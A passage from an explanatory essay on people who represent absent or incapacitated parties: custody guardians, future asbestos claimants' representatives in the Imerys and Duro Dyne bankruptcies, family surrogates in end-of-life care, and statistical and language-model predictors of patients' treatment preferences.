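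In 1993 about 850 Minnesota guardians handled roughly 6,300 cases, or between seven and eight each. At that rate an average guardian would need more than 13 years to reach 100 cases, and many of those would not involve a mother's claim of abuse. The state also had no regional or statewide system for handling complaints, so a pattern of complaints across several counties could easily have gone unnoticed.

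Researchers can get enough cases by combining those of many guardians, as the 2019 study did, but then they learn only about the average guardian and need the cases to be comparable. A court could make them comparable by assigning guardians at random from a list. Each guardian would get a similar mix of cases over time, and one who supported far fewer mothers than the others would stand out. The court would need a record of what each guardian recommended and why. Minnesota's auditors heard complaints that guardians often reported orally, and they recommended that every guardian file a written report with information supporting any recommendation.

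A lottery would not reveal a bias that all the guardians share, because none of them would stand out, but an experiment could. Researchers could give several hundred guardians the same case file, changing only whether the accusing parent is the mother or the father. If the guardians believed accusing fathers more often than accusing mothers, the facts of the case could not explain the difference. But the experiment would test only how guardians weigh evidence that somebody else has gathered. In a real case the guardian also decides whom to interview and what to ask, and the experiment would not detect bias in those decisions.

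## The Imerys bankruptcy: a representative paid by the other side

A guardian in a custody dispute may depend on a parent for fees, even though the guardian's advice could defeat that parent's case. In an asbestos bankruptcy, the company can pay the advocate for people it has harmed but who are not yet ill, and it can also choose that advocate and negotiate with them for months before any judge is involved. The leading decision on these advocates, called future claimants' representatives, is *In re Imerys Talc America* (2022), written by Judge Cheryl Ann Krause for the federal appeals court whose territory includes Delaware and New Jersey. The court upheld the appointment of a man whose law firm had also represented two of the company's insurers.

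### Claimants who are not yet ill

People exposed to asbestos may not fall ill until decades later. A company facing thousands of asbestos lawsuits can file under Chapter 11, the part of American bankruptcy law that lets a business settle its debts and keep operating. But if it settles only with people who are already ill, others will keep suing as they fall ill. These future claimants cannot vote on the settlement, and most don't know they will become ill.

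Johns-Manville, once the dominant American asbestos producer, went bankrupt in 1982, and Congress modelled a 1994 law on the company's way of handling this problem. Under that law, a bankrupt company puts money into a trust, and a court order called a channelling injunction sends all present and future asbestos claims to the trust. Nobody can then sue the company over asbestos. The injunction is valid only if the court has appointed a legal representative to protect future claimants and has found the terms fair to them. The company therefore needs a representative as much as future claimants do, and it has a reason to want one who will accept its terms.

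Present and future claimants both want the trust to start with as much money as possible, but their interests conflict over how to spend it. A trust that cannot pay claims in full pays each claimant a set percentage of the claim's value. Someone who is ill now does best with a high percentage and a quick, lenient review, because the money is unlikely to run out before she is paid. Someone who will fall ill in twenty years wants a low percentage and strict checks for fraud.

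Suppose a trust has a fixed $100 million and earns no interest. A thousand people are ill now and another thousand will fall ill later, each with a valid claim worth $200,000. The claims total $400 million, so the trust can pay everyone 25 percent of their claim.

| | Each present claimant gets | Left in the trust | Each later claimant gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 25 percent | $50,000 | $50 million | $50,000 |
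| Pays 40 percent | $80,000 | $20 million | $20,000 |
| Pays 40 percent, and also pays 250 invalid claims | $80,000 | nothing | nothing |

The present claimants lose nothing when the trust pays invalid claims, so they have little reason to insist on a stricter review. The 40 percent rate can also look fair, because the trust promises everyone the same rate. In *Vara v. Duro Dyne National Corp.*, a ruling in another asbestos bankruptcy, Judge Michael Shipp (2019) points out that a trust can start with a low percentage and raise it later. Getting money back from people it has overpaid would be much harder.

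### How Imerys chose James Patton

Imerys mined and processed talc that other manufacturers put into their products. More than 14,000 people had sued it by the time it filed for bankruptcy in February 2019. A few months before filing, it had hired James Patton, a partner at the Delaware law firm Young Conaway, to represent future claimants in negotiations over its plan. Patton hired his own firm as his lawyers. After filing, Imerys asked the bankruptcy court to appoint him to that role.

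Young Conaway had also represented two of Imerys's insurers, National Union and Continental, in *Warren Pumps*, a Delaware lawsuit in which two pump makers sued their insurers for coverage of asbestos injury claims. In the Imerys case, a representative for future claimants would want the insurers to pay as much as possible, so the firm might have to argue for a broad reading of insurance policies after arguing for a narrow one.

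Patton's engagement letter said that although Imerys paid him, his "sole responsibility and loyalty" was to future claimants. That promise is hard to enforce, since the people it protects do not know it exists. The letter also ended his job as soon as Imerys filed for bankruptcy, so he could continue only if the judge appointed him. This term was more useful because it gave the judge a real chance to choose someone else.

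Patton also gave the court a list of his firm's connections, including its work for National Union in disputes over asbestos coverage. Future claimants, like infants, could not respond to this disclosure, so it helped them only if someone else acted on it.

Within the firm, an "ethical wall" kept Patton's team from sharing information with the lawyers who handled insurance cases. Patton had never worked on *Warren Pumps*, and the firm had billed only a few hours on it since 2016 and none since 2018. Such a wall can protect confidential information, but a firm still has a reason to keep its insurance clients happy.

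National Union and Continental had also signed a waiver when they hired Young Conaway. They agreed that the firm could act for others in bankruptcies and asbestos trusts, even directly against them, as long as the matter was not substantially related to their own. Krause held that the waiver defeated their complaint that the firm had acted against its own clients. The future claimants, however, had not agreed to any waiver and could not have been asked to.

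The bankruptcy judge did the most for the future claimants. At the April 2019 hearing, the objectors barely mentioned *Warren Pumps*. In May the judge raised the firm's insurance work unprompted, postponed the appointment and ordered Patton to explain his part in that work. Patton described the wall and the waiver, and the judge appointed him on 3 June. A less careful judge might not have followed up on the same disclosure.

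### Who may object for people who are absent

Five insurers had objected to Patton before the 13 March deadline, arguing that his work for Imerys before the filing cast doubt on his independence. They did not mention *Warren Pumps* then, although the lawyer who cross-examined Patton for them was himself involved in that lawsuit. They brought it up on 17 May, after the judge had raised it.

The insurers would help fund the trust, so a tough representative would cost them money. They would gain if the tie to his firm's clients made Patton go easy on insurers. They could reasonably worry that Young Conaway might use confidential information from *Warren Pumps* against them, but they offered no facts to suggest that the firm had any such information. Krause concluded that they were apparently objecting to delay the case.

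She also limited who could bring the appeal. To appeal a bankruptcy order, someone must be a "person aggrieved", meaning the order affects their property, burdens or rights. National Union and Continental qualified because the alleged conflict involved them. Four other insurers said they could speak for future claimants, but the court dismissed their claims.

The same court had let insurers challenge a lawyer's conflict of interest in *Congoleum*, a 2005 asbestos case. Nobody else was likely to object in that case, the insurers seemed to be acting in good faith, and the court would probably not get another chance to consider the problem. But in Imerys, Krause reasoned, the two insurers from *Warren Pumps* could raise the conflict themselves. The law also makes the bankruptcy judge responsible for protecting future claimants, so they have less need for others to object on their behalf.

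That reasoning is persuasive for Imerys, where the judge had already found the problem. It is less reassuring for cases where the judge misses something, as Minnesota's judges probably did when they approved of guardians whose files had serious gaps. An insurer with selfish motives can still be right about a conflict, and so can a parent who complains about a guardian. The case for the rule is that appeals take time, and people who are already ill may die before the trust pays them.

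The rule applies to appeals, and insurers have other chances to be heard. A law firm's guide, *What Is an Asbestos Bankruptcy Trust Fund?*, notes that the Supreme Court reinforced their right to take part in these bankruptcies in *Truck Insurance Exchange v. Kaiser Gypsum* in 2024. Judges may therefore hear more objections, though mostly from companies that want to pay less. The U.S. Trustee, a Justice Department official who monitors bankruptcy cases, has no money at stake and is better placed to object on behalf of people who are absent. In Imerys, the U.S. Trustee asked the judge to consider other candidates but did not join the late objection about *Warren Pumps*.

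### What the court required of a representative

The Bankruptcy Code does not define who is fit to represent future claimants. Imerys and Patton wanted the court to use the Code's test for a "disinterested person". That test excludes the company's creditors, shareholders and insiders, anyone who was its director, officer or employee in the previous two years, and anyone whose interests are materially adverse to those of the creditors or the bankrupt estate. A person with no stake in the case could pass and still do very little for future claimants.

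Shipp had applied that test in *Duro Dyne* three years earlier. His best argument was that the trustee who runs an asbestos trust has more power over future claimants than their representative does, yet has to meet only the disinterestedness standard. He thought it would be strange to hold the representative to a higher standard.

The insurers asked for the guardian ad litem standard from a 2019 ruling in the bankruptcy of the Fairbanks Company in Georgia. According to Jones Day's *Third Circuit Sets Standard for Appointment of Future Claims Representatives*, the Fairbanks judge required "an objective, independent, and effective advocate" who would be diligent, competent and loyal. The insurers also wanted any actual conflict of interest to disqualify a candidate automatically.

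Krause adopted a fiduciary standard, which requires a representative to be independent of the company and the other parties, give undivided loyalty to future claimants, and be able to advocate effectively for their best interests. She noted that Congress had used the "disinterested person" test in eleven other sections of the Code but left it out of this one. Those sections concern people who must be impartial, while a future claimants' representative has to take a side. She considered the representative more like a member of a creditors' committee, who owes loyalty to the creditors the committee represents.

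Her standard is very close to the one for guardians ad litem, but she avoided the name because a guardian can legally bind the represented party and this representative cannot. The difference would mean little to a woman who falls ill in 2040, because the injunction takes away her right to sue anyway, on terms the representative helped to negotiate.

Krause rejected automatic disqualification. She told judges to consider the kind of conflict and how much it matters to future claimants, and said that a "merely technical" conflict need not rule a candidate out. The insurers argued that *Warren Pumps* raised similar questions about insurance policies, but under the professional rules the two cases must involve the same transaction or dispute, or there must be a substantial risk that confidential facts from one would help a client in the other. The insurers had shown neither, and the wall, the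 dormant case and Patton's reputation counted in his favour.

This was probably the right result on the little evidence available. Krause acknowledged that the record contained nothing about what Young Conaway might have learned in *Warren Pumps*, and blamed the insurers for raising the matter so late. The future claimants had no part in that delay, but they would bear much of the harm if the firm had learned something relevant.

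### The case against the company's nominee

Patton's insurance work was a fairly weak reason to distrust him. It is more troubling that Imerys picked him. Someone other than the future claimants has to pay their representative, just as someone other than the user often pays for an AI assistant, but the company that pays the representative does not also have to be the one that chooses him.

The Justice Department's *U.S. Trustee Program Files Objection* announced the first challenge of this kind, in the 2018 bankruptcy of Duro Dyne, which made parts for heating and ventilation systems. Duro Dyne and lawyers for its present claimants had searched together for a representative, and the company chose Lawrence Fitzpatrick. The U.S. Trustee objected that the people who had picked and paid Fitzpatrick were "the very parties that he will be required to negotiate with".

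Fitzpatrick's contract gave him some leverage. His fees had no cap, and Duro Dyne had no right to control his work and could not file for bankruptcy unless he agreed to a plan. But it could dismiss him for failing to pursue negotiations productively, and a company might say that about anyone who held out for better terms.

At a hearing, an insurer's lawyer asked Fitzpatrick what he had changed in the draft terms, and he could not recall any changes. Other evidence showed several, including a filing fee and a limit on payments for less serious diseases, so that 90 percent of the money would go to people with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. When the lawyer pressed for details, the judge stopped the questions, partly because future and present claimants had been sharing confidential information as allies against the insurers.

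Shipp upheld that decision. He reasoned that the content of the negotiations was more relevant to Fitzpatrick's effectiveness than to whether he had a disqualifying interest, which is all the disinterestedness test covers. Krause's standard also requires a representative to be effective, so judges should find it harder to exclude such questions as irrelevant, though they could still exclude them as confidential. Fitzpatrick also testified that he was not yet "adverse" to the present claimants, because nobody had set the payment percentage. Future claimants most needed a tough negotiator on that issue, and he may have been one, but the judge appointed him before he had faced it.

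The U.S. Trustee also questioned repeat appointments. Fitzpatrick already represented future claimants in six completed bankruptcies and three unfinished ones, and Patton served six trusts. Some honest representatives bargain harder than others, and companies that know the candidates' records will tend to nominate the easier ones. Future claimants then get softer advocates on average, even if no representative ever thinks about the next job. Support from the present claimants' lawyers offers little reassurance, because they too would prefer someone who does not fight hard over the percentage.

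In the Fairbanks case, the trustee opposed Patton himself, arguing in the *Amended Objection of the United States Trustee to Debtor's Motion* that the court must find the best candidate without deferring to the company. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the objection also linked Patton to trusts with weak protection against fraud and inflated professional fees. Lexis Legal News (2019) quotes the trustee's proposal as "shifting the paradigm away from decades of established practice". The trustee nominated three rivals, and all four candidates testified, according to Midpage's *In re Fairbanks Co* (2019).

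Judge Paul Bonapfel agreed that the company's choice deserved no deference. The American Bankruptcy Institute quotes him as writing that "costs cannot trump process". He still appointed Patton, according to Mealey's (2019). Mealey's also reported that a month earlier, a Delaware judge had rejected the trustee's candidates in the Maremont bankruptcy and appointed the company's choice. Including Duro Dyne and Imerys, judges appointed the company's nominee in all four disputes.

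This does not prove that judges approved nominees without scrutiny, because companies may have nominated the best-qualified people. The best evidence for that is Fairbanks, where Bonapfel compared Patton with three others. Krause makes a similar point about expertise, citing a 2010 RAND study that listed the representatives for 29 of the largest active and proposed trusts. Seven of those representatives served two or more trusts. Firms with experience in asbestos bankruptcies also tend to handle asbestos insurance disputes, so a strict ban on conflicts like Patton's would exclude many of the people who know the work best.

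Experienced representatives are scarce partly because of how courts fill the job. Representatives gain experience through appointments, and companies usually nominate them, so a judge who always prefers the most experienced candidate will keep choosing from people companies have nominated before. Judges could instead appoint a capable newcomer and let that person hire experienced lawyers and claims forecasters.

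Timing is a harder problem, because a company that wants to agree on a plan before filing needs someone to negotiate with before there is a case in which a judge could appoint anyone. After the filing, the judge can still appoint a different person to review the deal. In Duro Dyne, the bankruptcy judge said that any replacement for Fitzpatrick could not stay on once the trust was running. That would remove the prospect of years of fees as a reason to approve a poor plan, and the same rule would have made sense for Fitzpatrick.

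Getting good terms at the start matters because the representative has much less power later. Under Duro Dyne's proposed trust agreement, the trustee needs the representative's consent to change the payment percentage. But a representative who does not reply in time is treated as having consented, and one who refuses must show that the refusal was justified.

### What later claimants have received

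Companies set up 60 asbestos trusts between 1988 and 2011, with about $37 billion in total assets, according to a report by the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO). Future claimants also had a representative in the Manville bankruptcy, but the company badly misjudged what its trust could afford. Its 1986 plan predicted 83,000 to 100,000 claims over the trust's whole life, all to be paid in full. More than 100,000 arrived within a year of the trust's opening in 1988, as its chief financial officer told the Senate (Lederer (2005), in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*).

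In 1990 the trust cut its payments from 100 percent of a claim's value to 10 percent. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the trust hoped to raise the figure once it knew more about future claims. Instead, the trust cut it to 5 percent in 2001. By September 2005 the trust had received more than 690,000 claims.

The second cut, from 10 percent to 5 percent of a claim's value, reduced payments to the sickest people, those with mesothelioma, by only about an eighth before inflation. In 2002 the trust raised the standard value of their claims from $200,000 to $350,000, so the standard payment fell from $20,000 to $17,500. Claimants paid at either rate received far less than anyone paid in full before 1990.

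Lederer attributes the shortfall to bad forecasts, which could explain it without any disloyalty. In 1983, Alexander Walker estimated that there would most likely be 45,000 claims by 2009. He also warned that the total could pass 600,000 if many people with only slight changes on their x-rays filed claims, and the trust eventually received about 573,000 claims for conditions other than cancer. Even a loyal representative who trusted the central estimate would have approved payments that were far too high. Insisting on starting with low payments until the claims came in would have saved a great deal of money for later claimants, whatever the forecast.

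Payment cuts have been common at other asbestos trusts. Claims Journal (2016) quotes the head of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute, which campaigns on behalf of business, as saying that 23 trusts had reduced their payments. In the second quarter of 2023, five trusts cut their payment percentages and two raised them, according to Goldberg Segalla's *2023 Second Quarterly Asbestos Bankruptcy Trust Alert* (2023). One trust cut its percentage from 19.7 to 13.5, so a person who claimed after the change would get nearly a third less for the same disease. But the Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust's *Payment Percentage Adjustment* (2015) announced a rise from 6.5 to 7.7 percent, after the trustees had consulted the representative for future claimants.

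A cut may mean that the trust overpaid earlier claimants, but it also preserves money for people who have yet to fall ill, so a good representative may push for one. These figures also do not distinguish between representatives nominated by companies and those judges found independently, so nobody can tell from them whether the company's choice of advocate costs future claimants money.

### Talc bankruptcies in 2026

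Imerys has still not finished its bankruptcy. Problems with the creditors' vote derailed an earlier plan, according to Law360's *Judge Hopes To Avoid Vote Issue Repeat In Talc Ch. 11 Plan* (2024). Law360's case timeline, *Imerys Talc America, Inc., et al*, shows that a hearing on the replacement plan stopped in April 2025 over the treatment of foreign claims and resumed in February 2026. As of 6 September 2026, the judge had not ruled, and one of the company's law firms had submitted its eighty-fifth monthly bill. The insurers had asked for further delay, and the future claimants' representative had joined the company in opposing it, according to ElevenFlo's docket summary (2026).

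Other companies are trying to move faster by agreeing on terms first. Law360's *Bath Product Maker Vi-Jon Hits Ch. 11 With $25M Talc Deal* reports that Vi-Jon filed in Delaware in August 2026 with a plan for a trust funded by $25 million in cash and some insurance rights. Miyoshi America filed in April 2026 with a $20 million trust already agreed. Its lawyers at Mayer Brown (2026) say it had negotiated with representatives of the present claimants and with Shelley Chapman, a retired judge who acted for future ones. The present claimants then voted on the plan before the company filed. People who fall ill later could not vote, and only Chapman agreed to the plan on their behalf. If there are more of them than expected, they will have to share whatever is left of the $20 million.

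## Relatives who decide for incapacitated patients

When researchers ask people which treatments a spouse or parent would want, about a third of the answers are wrong. Relatives make these mistakes even though they seem free of the faults of a representative whom the other side chose and paid. A wife deciding whether her unconscious husband should go on a ventilator, for example, is unpaid, has usually known him for decades, and wants him treated well.

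### How a relative gets the job

In American intensive care units, at least 70 percent of deaths follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*. Only about 5 percent of patients can make that decision themselves.

Many patients never name a surrogate. Most states then give doctors a ranked list of relatives to turn to, as Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) explain in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* The spouse usually comes first.

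American doctors ask the surrogate for substituted judgment before best interests, while British surrogates consider both together. The American order preserves the patient's control over treatment. It also has a practical justification, which *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* sets out: often no option is medically superior. A ventilator might give a man six more months, mostly in hospital. Whether those months are worth having depends on how he weighs time against discomfort, which his doctors cannot learn from his scans.

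Doctors are the main check on a surrogate, but they are poorly placed to spot a mistake. In several studies that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, physicians predicted patients' wishes even less accurately than relatives did. Doctors who disagree with a surrogate can go to an ethics committee or a court, but they have little reason to when a wife is sincerely mistaken about what her husband would want. He could have replaced her while he was competent, but now that he is unconscious, he depends on someone else to object.

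### How researchers measured accuracy

Relatives are asked to decide partly because they are assumed to be the best at predicting what the patient would choose. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review of 16 studies by Shalowitz and colleagues, tested this assumption. Each study described situations in which patients could not decide for themselves. In one, patients imagined that a stroke had left them in a coma for months, on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake, and said whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped. The surrogate separately predicted the patient's answer, and the researchers counted how often the two matched.

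The studies used 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 paired responses. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for random guessing between two options.

How often surrogates are right depends heavily on the questions. Shalowitz and colleagues (2007) analysed mostly easier scenarios and found that surrogates were right 78 percent of the time. In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies that included scenarios about cognitive impairment and found accuracy from 33 to 100 percent, with a median of 71.

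A relative can also score highly at predicting a patient's wishes while knowing very little about the patient. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 667 people in Switzerland who were aged 50 and over and had partners. About 95 percent would forgo life-prolonging treatment if an accident or illness left them incapacitated and doctors thought recovery unlikely. When asked to predict their partner's answer to the same question, 81 percent were right, 8 percent were wrong and the rest had no idea. A stranger could have done better by assuming that everyone would refuse.

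Hypothetical scenarios are an imperfect test because nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether the surrogate chose correctly. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that real decisions are less accurate, since frightened and grieving relatives may struggle to take in the medical facts. But a real surrogate can question the doctors and talk to the rest of the family, which a questionnaire does not allow. The American Bar Foundation (2014) compares these studies to the "Newlywed Game", a television quiz in which couples guess each other's answers. It objects that the studies assume patients' preferences are knowable and that "time stands still".

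### Why relatives get it wrong

Many surrogates seem to choose what they would want for themselves, which psychologists call projection. In *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007), people were wrong about their spouse's preferences 13 percent of the time in a scenario involving cognitive impairment and 26 percent of the time in one involving physical pain. They tended to attribute their own preferences to the spouse.

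Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, looked only at surrogates' wrong predictions of what seriously ill patients wanted. Of 144 surrogates who were wrong about resuscitation, 62.5 percent had predicted what they themselves wanted for the patient. The same was true of 88.4 percent of the 294 who were wrong about whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain. With two options, a surrogate's own wish might match a wrong prediction about half the time by chance, so the resuscitation figure is only modest evidence that surrogates project their wishes onto patients. The second figure is much stronger evidence, but a surrogate's belief about what the patient wants may also shape the surrogate's own wish. For example, a son may want his mother to live as long as possible because he believes she wants to.

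Projection can give the right answer. If a couple agree on two-thirds of these questions, a husband who knows nothing about his wife's views and gives his own will be right two-thirds of the time. The surrogates in the review did about as well, so their 68 percent accuracy does not show that they knew much about the individual patient.

Besides this bias, relatives have something like a conflict of interest, because they do not want to lose the patient. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 British people in relationships about a burdensome treatment that might save a life or leave the patient badly impaired. Participants gave the minimum chance of success they would require for themselves, the minimum they thought their partner would require, and the minimum they would accept on their partner's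 behalf.

Their predictions for their partner barely differed from their own choices, as we would expect if they were projecting. But when they decided for their partner, they accepted a chance of success about five percentage points lower than they thought the partner would want. The difference was small, but they were departing from their own best guess, so knowing the partner better would not necessarily have removed it.

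### Overriding a written wish

In *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) tested what people do when they know what the patient wanted. They recruited 1,466 American adults online and analysed the answers of 1,445. Each respondent read about three unconscious 85-year-olds hospitalised after a sudden illness such as a heart attack. One had dementia, another was permanently bedridden, and for the third both were true.

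The researchers randomly varied whether the patient had written an advance directive while healthy, and whether it asked for life-extending treatment or comfort care. Respondents then said which of the two kinds of care the patient's spouse should choose. The table shows how many went against the directive.

| | Patient had asked for life-extending treatment | Patient had asked for comfort care |
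|---|---|---|
| Patient has dementia | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Patient has a physical impairment only | 7.8% | 23.1% |

Respondents overrode requests for both life-extending treatment and comfort care. A simple explanation is that they were readiest to override a directive when they disagreed with the patient about whether that life was worth prolonging. Some may have reasonably doubted that a healthy person who asked for life-extending treatment had imagined living with dementia, but that doubt does not explain why nearly a quarter also overrode bedridden patients who had asked for comfort care.

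Respondents' own preferences mattered most when the patient's were unclear. For dementia patients with no directive, 11 percent of respondents who wanted only comfort care for themselves chose to extend the patient's life. Among those who would want their own life extended even if they could no longer live independently, 51 percent did. A directive narrowed this 40-point gap to 18 points if it asked for life-extending treatment and 11 points if it asked for comfort care. Directives therefore seem to help a good deal, though the researchers could not assign respondents' own preferences at random, so other differences between the two groups may account for part of the gap.

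Among respondents who mentioned personal experience of dementia or end-of-life decisions, 47 percent followed a dementia patient's request for life-extending treatment, compared with 74 percent of the others. They may have understood the illness better than the patient did when writing the directive. But a patient who really wanted treatment would have been worse off with one of them making the decision.

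All the respondents were advising an imaginary spouse, so the experiment cannot show how often real spouses override a directive. It does show that people can know a patient's wishes and still not follow them, whereas the accuracy studies measure only whether relatives know those wishes.

### Choosing the right person and talking to them

In the 2006 review, surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than relatives from the state's list. Earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy either.

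Studies disagree about whether conversations with patients make surrogates more accurate. Clayton and colleagues list a 1998 study of 300 pairs in which surrogates had nearly twice the odds of being right about the patient's wishes if the patient had talked to them in detail about end-of-life care. But families who have such talks may understand each other better anyway. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites two randomised trials, which avoid that problem, and neither found that conversations made surrogates more accurate.

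Many of these conversations are probably too vague. A woman who says she never wants to be kept alive by machines has not told her husband whether to treat her pneumonia if she has moderate dementia. In one small experiment that Clayton and colleagues describe, every surrogate who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia correctly predicted the wishes of the person they represented, compared with a third of those who had only heard a description. The experiment involved just 14 pairs, so researchers should repeat it with many more before hospitals rely on it.

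Nicholas and colleagues conclude instead that patients should choose a surrogate who wants the same treatment they do. This makes sense if surrogates often project their own wishes onto patients, because a surrogate who shares the patient's wishes will then usually decide correctly. A woman who would refuse a ventilator may be safer with a friend who would also refuse one than with a devoted husband who would accept it. His affection gives him a reason to try hard to represent her, but it does not mean he knows what she wants, and it may make her wish harder for him to carry out.

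### Whether accuracy is the right goal

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies. In ten of them, at least half the patients changed their preferences over time. The amount of change was related to how often researchers interviewed patients, which is unsurprising because each extra interview is another chance to record a different answer. Patients' health, mood and understanding of their prognosis also played a part.

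Changes in patients' preferences limit how accurate any surrogate can be. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, cite research in which about 70 percent of patients' end-of-life preferences were stable. Suppose a husband has a 68 percent chance of knowing his wife's present answer to a yes-or-no question, and she has a 70 percent chance of giving the same answer when the decision arrives. If his mistakes are unrelated to her changes of mind, he has only a 57 percent chance of being right about her later wish (0.68 × 0.70, plus 0.32 × 0.30 for the cases where he is wrong now and she changes her mind). Even if he knew her present answer for certain, his chance would be only 70 percent.

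*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Only 61 percent were consistent about whether extending life was important to them, while at least 80 percent were consistent about each of five other priorities, including comfort and independence. A surrogate may therefore do better to learn what the patient cares about in general than to memorise answers about particular treatments. However, the importance of extending life, which matters most in deciding whether to keep someone alive, was the least stable priority.

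Another objection is that some patients want a relative to decide, whatever the relative chooses. If a man tells his daughter to do whatever she can live with, and she accepts a treatment that he would have refused, an accuracy study would count her choice as an error even though she did what he asked.

It is unclear how many patients feel this way. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* pools four studies and estimates that 54 percent of patients preferred to have surrogates decide for them (confidence interval 17 to 90 percent). One of the studies reported 2 percent, and excluding it raises the estimate to 71 percent. These patients may still have expected their relatives to choose what the patients themselves would have chosen. Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which most patients preferred a more accurate way of making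 decisions to one that was less stressful for their families.

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 surrogates who had recently made decisions for incapacitated patients, and asked about software that predicts what such a patient would choose. Most liked the idea, but 24 thought the surrogate should decide whether to use it. They reasoned that the person with the responsibility should also have the authority. Some said they had been choosing what was best for the patient, although substituted judgment requires choosing what the patient would have wanted.

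Wendler and Rid (2011), in *Systematic Review*, examined 40 studies, covering 2,854 surrogates, of how deciding for others affects the people who do it. HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden* reports that the surrogates' distress often lasted months and sometimes years. In research that Howard and colleagues cite, a third of relatives who made decisions in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82 percent of those who made end-of-life decisions. Grief could explain much of that difference, since these relatives would have grieved whoever made the decision.

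Not knowing what the patient wanted is a major source of this distress, so surrogates who feel sure suffer less, but many are overconfident. A study described in Yale Daily News' *Surrogates overly confident of patients treatment preferences* (2018) found that 75 percent of surrogates were extremely confident that they could decide as the patient would, but only 21 percent knew how the patient had rated every health state in the survey. Knowing every rating is a strict test, but confidence was also high in the Swiss survey, where more than 80 percent thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Warning surrogates how often people like them are wrong might lead to better decisions but also cause surrogates more distress.

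Howard and colleagues suggest that patients and surrogates discuss both treatments and how decisions about them will be made. A patient can say whether her surrogate must follow her wishes or may depart from them, and ask whether he is willing to decide on those terms. If he isn't, she can still name somebody else.

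## AI that predicts what an incapacitated patient would choose

About a quarter to a third of adults in hospital cannot make an important decision for themselves when one arises, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). The relatives who usually decide for them are wrong about their wishes roughly a third of the time. Preference predictors, which estimate the patient's choice from data, might do better. In a Swiss test, the best model correctly predicted whether people wanted resuscitation 70.6 percent of the time, more often than their own partners did. But always guessing that the person wanted resuscitation would have been right about 65 percent of the time.

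### Two ways to predict a choice

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman called S. Her heart stopped, and the lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree strongly about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

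The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out one kind of predictor in 2014, developing an idea from 2007. Researchers would survey a large, representative sample of the public. Respondents would give facts about themselves, such as age, religion and education, and say which treatments they would want in various medical situations. Researchers would use the answers to build a statistical model that relates these facts to treatment choices. S's doctors would enter her details and get the probability that she would refuse a given treatment. If 70 percent of young married women with her background would refuse tube feeding in her condition, the probability for S would be about 70 percent.

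Critics objected that this does not respect S as an individual, even if the estimate is accurate, because it ignores her own reasons. Earp and colleagues designed a personalised predictor in response. With permission from S or her surrogate, researchers would collect her emails, social media posts, medical records and any answers she had given to questions about treatment. They would take an existing language model, which has learned to predict the next word from a huge amount of general text, and fine-tune it, meaning train it further, on S's material so that its output moved closer to what she would have written. They could give her medical records more weight than her shopping history by training on the records more times. Her doctors could then ask the model about tube feeding, and it might indicate that S, unlike most women of her age, would want the feeding to continue.

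This predictor would sometimes look for the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values rather than the one she would actually have chosen. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* gives the example of a patient whose morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse a drip. The model should set that fear aside. That seems right for needles, but it makes the model harder to test. If a prediction contradicts what the patient said, the model may be wrong or the patient may have been inconsistent, and her answer alone isn't enough to tell which.

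Rid and Wendler described three levels of authority for a predictor. Its prediction could inform a discussion between the doctors and the surrogate. It could be a weak default, which doctors follow unless the surrogate objects. Or it could be a strong default, which doctors follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. Earp and colleagues want families to be free to ignore the prediction, unless the patient was known to want it used.

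### Seventy percent compared with what?

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built the first machine-learning version of the population model, which they describe in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used data from 1,811 people in the Swiss part of a European survey on ageing, who had said whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. Two of the team, Starke and Jox, had earlier published doubts about the personalised kind of model.

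The researchers trained three models. One used only demographic facts, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. To test each model, they split the respondents into five groups, trained it on four and predicted the answers of the fifth, repeating this for each group. All three models predicted the answers more accurately than the respondents' partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6 percent.

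This tool is less useful than it sounds because most people want CPR. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) analysed a similar sample from the same Swiss survey and found that 65.2 percent wanted it. Guessing yes for everyone would therefore be right about 65 percent of the time. The best model improves on this by about five points, which removes roughly a sixth of the mistakes.

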